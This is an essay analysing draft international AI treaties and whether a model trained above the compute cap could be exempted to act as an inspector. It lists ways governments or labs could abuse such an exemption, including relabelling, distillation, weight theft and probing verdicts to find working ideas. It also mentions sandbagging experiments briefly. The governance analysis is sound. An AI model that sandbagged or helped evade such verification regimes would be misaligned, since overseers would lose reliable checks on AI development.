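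Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same group of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Schedule 1 also contains saxitoxin, a poison that laboratories use in medical tests. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* incorporates a 1999 change that waived the 30-day notice for sending up to 5 milligrams of it abroad for such uses. Still, a chemical inspector can usually begin by identifying a substance and measuring how much is present, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, which no instrument can measure.

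The rules would also go out of date faster than those for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas they expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. A fixed compute cap allows more capable AI each year.

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The planners of 1946 hoped to attract good people by letting them do frontline research as well as inspection. An AI authority that made the same offer would become a frontier developer itself.

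## Can an exemption for verification systems be written without a loophole?

If the parties want an inspector stronger than their agreement allows, they have to let somebody build it. They could use the fourth paragraph of Article IV in Scher and colleagues' draft, although it doesn't mention inspectors.

### What the draft clause permits

The clause lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and any other activity that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight. It can also create a presumption that the body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China each have a veto.

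An inspector might qualify as a safety evaluation, since it tests other people's models, or the Director-General could declare it safe. But the Director-General isn't very independent of the two governments that would want the inspector, because their Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them.

The exemption clause doesn't appear to lift the ordinary requirements for approved methods and for written consent from US and Chinese inspectors. It also covers only training, so engineers who tried to invent a better way to train the AI inspector might still break the separate restrictions on research.

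The clause is much weaker on size, time and what happens to the finished model. It sets no upper limit on the size of an exempt run and no expiry date. It doesn't specify who keeps the model, where it runs or what else it may do. It also doesn't mention the ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so the technical body may be unable to authorise training an old model further, which is the cheapest improvement.

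The veto also has a gap, because the draft sets no deadline for using it. If a government can block an exemption only before it starts, ending the exemption later would require a new decision, which the other government could veto.

Article III may also contain a loophole. The Director-General can change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. The text doesn't rule out raising the thresholds. At 4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, 10,000 chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP in those 30 days, ten times the level of the ban. Either government could veto the change or refuse to approve the run, so the loophole would be hard to use secretly, but an exemption for inspectors should still close it.

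### What a diverted inspector would be worth

Suppose the parties train an inspector with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers who obey the cap will take a year to match the inspector. Anyone who keeps a copy and uses it for other work would have a year's lead over those developers. The parties can't separate this danger from the benefit, because the same extra year of progress would make the inspector better at its job.

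The lead lasts longer if the agreement's research ban works, since developers under the cap then improve more slowly.

| Inspector's training compute | Lead if needs fall 3 times a year | If they fall 1.5 times | If they fall 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the cap | 1 year | 2.7 years | 6 years |
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 12.6 years |

These figures compare the inspector with new models that comply with the agreement. In the first few years, some models from before the agreement might match the inspector, and a government that ignored the cap could catch up as fast as its chips allowed.

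### Six ways to abuse an exemption

The simplest way to abuse the exemption is to call a frontier model an inspector. Both have to read code, interpret training logs and reason about AI research, so the label would be hard to disprove. If the agreement permits only one inspector above the cap, held jointly by both governments, then every other run above the cap is a violation and nobody has to judge its purpose, much as the 1946 plan would have treated any uranium mine outside the Authority's control.

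The purpose of the one permitted run would still be hard to verify. Its engineers could add training in cyberattack or chip design, and no team could read all the data to check. A company might also use one of the draft's other exemptions, for instance by presenting a general-purpose model as medical technology. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous AI work.

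Another project could reuse the inspector by copying its parameters or by training a second model on its answers, which researchers call distillation. Copying leaves no mark on the original, so a ban on exporting the parameters depends on guards and secure hardware. But a narrow output channel helps a great deal. A 700-gigabyte model contains 5.6 trillion bits. If the sealed room released 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts a day, leaking the model through them would take about 15 million years, so a thief would need a storage drive or another connection.

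The draft's training limits would do little against distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. A developer could therefore train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly 24 billion tokens of the inspector's answers without reaching 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins. Restricting the answers is more effective. Another model would learn little from bare verdicts, but an accused government will demand reasons, and a few good explanations could be valuable for training. In the sandbagging experiments, training on a single correct answer sharply raised one model's scores. The inspector should therefore explain only what engineers need to repeat its finding.

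Engineers can also take what they learned to their next job. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe this danger in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposes a single international AI laboratory. The laboratory's researchers might find ways to get the same ability from smaller and safer systems. If those methods spread, other developers could apply them to the largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries, and bar former staff from similar AI projects.

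If the inspector's engineers may use only approved methods, they have fewer secrets that could leak. But the draft has a single list of approved methods for everyone, so adding a new technique for the inspector would also make it legal for other developers to use in training.

Practical experience of a large training run is harder to contain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They also quote the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Governments could track where so few people work, and could pay them to stay in permitted jobs, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear researchers, but they couldn't stop a returning engineer from giving advice.

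Operators may claim that the inspector has to keep growing, and they will sometimes be right, because violators improve too. The parties could borrow the International Court of Justice's whaling test and ask whether a smaller model could do the job. But nobody can measure how well a larger inspector performs until somebody has trained it, and the parties are arguing about whether to permit that training.

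The operators could get some evidence without breaking the cap by training inspectors with 10^22, 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, giving all three the same planted violations, and measuring how much detection improves. If it barely improves over that range, there is little reason to expect much improvement at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it rises steadily, the operators have a case for a larger inspector, though the trend might not continue. The test would need many planted violations, since 300 would not reliably distinguish an inspector that catches 90% from one that catches 92%. If each inspector were given a separate set of violations instead, each set would need about 3,200 for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

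Even with a fixed size, operators can reserve more computing time than they need. At the same chip speed as before, 1,000 chips need about 87 days to perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the operators reserve them for 120 days to allow for breakdowns and failed experiments, the 33 spare days are enough for another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the cap on an ordinary model.

The parties could instead grant a total of 87,000 chip-days, including experiments and failures, and have inspectors from both countries watch the chips being switched off when it ran out. But engineers who made the chips work 50% faster would get 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP from the same allowance, so counting operations directly would be better once both governments trusted the meters.

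Finally, a government might leave the agreement and keep the inspector. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), such as advanced chipmaking equipment. The article doesn't mention model parameters, but it is meant to ensure that the state cannot deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds, so other parties could argue that the state must surrender or disable the inspector too. But the state could hide a copy and run it on a cluster too small to need monitoring.

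Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures against withdrawal that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or they could move important AI infrastructure to third countries. An easier measure for the inspector would be to encrypt the stored model and give each government half of the key.

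Other governments should also keep the inspector running until the departing state's chips are gone, and only then delete it. They most need to inspect the state during the year of notice, to make sure it gives up its chips.

The table matches these abuses with the terms that might prevent them.

| Term | Abuse it addresses | What the parties can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
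| One jointly held system | Relabelling | That no other known run exceeds the cap | That the permitted run has no second purpose |
| Fixed compute budget | Padding | Chips, hours and power use at the site | That no preparatory work took place elsewhere |
| Approved methods only | Taking methods to other projects | Training code against the list | What former staff tell colleagues |
| Outputs limited to verdicts | Distillation | Everything that leaves by the official channel | That nobody misuses the questions |
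| No export of parameters | Reuse | Doors, drives and connections | That no copy has already left |
| Test of need | Constant growth | Results on planted violations | That the cases resemble real cheating |
| Expiry date | Constant growth | The date and whether the model is running | That neither side lets it lapse to hide a violation |
| Joint deletion | Breakout after withdrawal | Deletion of the known copies | That there are no others |

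The budget and the limit to one system are the easiest terms to verify, because inspectors would already be watching the chips and power meters they need. The terms on copying matter most in a breakout and are the hardest to verify.

### A specimen clause and its weaknesses

The following clause combines the eight terms. It is an invented example, and no draft treaty contains it.

> The technical body may train and keep one model above 10^24 FLOP, solely to check compliance with this Agreement. Both members of the Executive Council shall hold the model jointly. The body shall use only approved methods and no more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, including failed runs, experiments and the generation of training data. It shall not begin until tests show that a model within the ordinary limit cannot do the work, and either Council member may review those tests. The model shall run only at a site that both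 Council members guard, and shall release only verdicts and the evidence needed to repeat them. Nobody may remove its parameters or train another model on its output. This exemption ends after two years, and both Council members shall then witness the deletion of every copy.

The technical body could get around the compute budget by taking an old model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, training it with 3 × 10^24 more, and arguing that it had used only the permitted amount. Paragraph 2 should therefore count the compute used to train any model the body starts from. The phrase "one model" is also too loose, since developers save many versions during training and could adapt each to a different task. The clause should permit one final file, which the parties can identify by its hash, and require the body to delete the other versions.

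The limit on outputs has a subtler weakness, because a verdict can reveal which research ideas work. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas for making training more efficient and only one works. It puts 500 of them into the code it submits for inspection. If a reliable inspector flags the code, the working idea is among those 500; otherwise it is in the other half. By halving the list each time, the laboratory can find the idea in about ten inspections, and it receives only about ten bits of information in total.

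Each flag would bring human investigators, so a laboratory would risk a lot by repeating this. But it could describe the changes as bug fixes, and its own government might help it. The technical body could make the trick much harder by withholding verdicts from the laboratory until people had investigated them, and by refusing to keep inspecting slightly altered versions of the same code.

The expiry date works only if extra human inspections replace the AI inspector when either government refuses to renew the exemption. The draft's procedure for visiting suspicious sites, the challenge inspection, would not guarantee those extra inspections. Article X requires the Executive Council's consensus for each challenge inspection, so the United States and China can each block one on their own territory. It also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The exemption would need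 another paragraph saying that, if the AI inspector stopped work, each government would get a fixed number of visits that nobody could veto.

Joint guards and split keys might not protect the model in a crisis. The keys protect it in storage, but the chips must use its parameters while it runs, so a host government that seized the building might be able to extract them. A site in a third country would make seizure harder for the two governments with the most to gain, but it would give the host country a chance to steal the model.

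No wording can bind the United States and China if they agree to get around it. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, while other member states can only recommend changes. The two governments could therefore extend the exemption together and have the strongest new model in the world to themselves.

Scher and colleagues answer a broader version of this worry by arguing that having no agreement would be worse, since perhaps one to ten people might then control the first superintelligence. This supports the agreement as a whole, but not this exemption. Their suggested safeguards against abuse of government power, such as narrow authority and transparency, are more useful here. The technical body could publish every exemption and its test results. Renewals could wait for the review conference that the draft requires every three years, to which all parties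 are invited. The exemption would then need to last three years instead of two. Other states still couldn't stop a renewal, but they would know about it and could threaten to leave.

### No exemption at all

The parties could decide not to have an exemption. Nobody would then have to define an inspector or decide whether one was needed. The parties could still use human experts, unchanged models from before the agreement, and new inspectors trained with up to 10^24 FLOP.

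Refusing an exemption would leave the inspector weaker, about a year behind one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the threefold rate. A violator wouldn't accept the same handicap. The tests on smaller inspectors would help to show whether that year matters for inspection. If better tools or access to training data made up the difference, refusing an exemption would weaken inspection very little.

An agreement without a flat ban needs no exemption. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold above which developers face audits of their models, information security and governance practices. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. An AI inspector would face the same audits as any other large model. But companies could keep building stronger models as long as they passed the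 audits, and inspectors would have to keep up.

### An exemption for one laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues would exempt a whole laboratory, not just one model. Their proposed consortium, MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for everyone else, the same as in Scher and colleagues' draft. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and would later control the supply of AI chips.

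The laboratory would be isolated from the internet, its staff would undergo background checks, and each team would know only part of the work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

 

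This arrangement would end most relabelling, since no other laboratory could claim an exemption under any name. It could also attract experts that a pure inspectorate might struggle to hire. *Taking control* (2023), which supports the same proposal, would also task MAGIC with preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. MAGIC would then be the obvious place to build an AI inspector.

But the exemption would no longer be limited to inspection. The specimen clause is meant to stop the exempt model from growing, while MAGIC's plan includes growth, provided each step proves safe. The same organisation would own the strongest models and police everyone else's. A government that seized or quietly controlled it could gain much more than a year's lead.

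Hausenloy and colleagues admit that concentrating safety research in one place could make it slower and less inventive, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. They also see a conflict between broad membership and secrecy, so they propose letting many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most sensitive research. That may be good security, but most members would be obeying a ban while a handful of countries supplied the people who understood the exempt models.

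Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that governments can keep such work secret, even with 130,000 people involved. The project is a poor example for a jointly run laboratory, because Soviet spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to Moscow. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and licensing for models above a certain size. A global research project called GUARD would come later. The proposal relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of politicians, and critics doubt that China's political system would allow this. They also warn that a country may lose its reasons to comply as it becomes able to make its own advanced chips. A shared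 laboratory or inspector would be vulnerable to the same change, since joint control lasts only as long as both sides want it.

### A wider exemption for safety work

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a more permissive approach in response to the AI company employees who had asked for ways to pace automated AI research. The US government would identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to safer uses, such as new applications of existing AI, research on making models safer, or work on society's defences against misuse.

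IFP's proposal is a domestic policy, not a treaty exemption, but it would have a similar effect because safety work could expand while riskier research slowed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would write guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. IFP doesn't claim that current risks justify moving resources, but it wants the plans ready beforehand. It expects that AI could still improve much faster than today under a paced system.

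The approach is attractive for verification, which needs money, chips and skilled people. IFP separately recommends a consortium to develop verification tools and a data centre built so that outsiders can check what happens inside it. None of this requires a model above a treaty limit.

However, it would be too broad as a rule for exempting large models. Safety and capability are often hard to separate, as Ren, Basart and colleagues found with safety benchmarks. A company told to move 1,000 chips to safety research could relabel some of its existing projects as safety research and continue them. IFP acknowledges that the government would still have to decide which activities to pace and where the resources should go.

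Letting a private company keep an exempt inspector would also conflict with IFP's aims. One of IFP's five policy criteria is to avoid new regulatory powers that could concentrate control in a few companies. IFP also warns about the growing gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. A company that kept a verification model above everyone else's capability limit would widen that gap.

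The parties should therefore fund verification generously within the ordinary limits and decide separately whether to allow an inspector that exceeds them. They would do best to write the exemption before anyone has a particular model to protect, but not use it until inspectors trained under the cap have failed a test that both governments accepted in advance.
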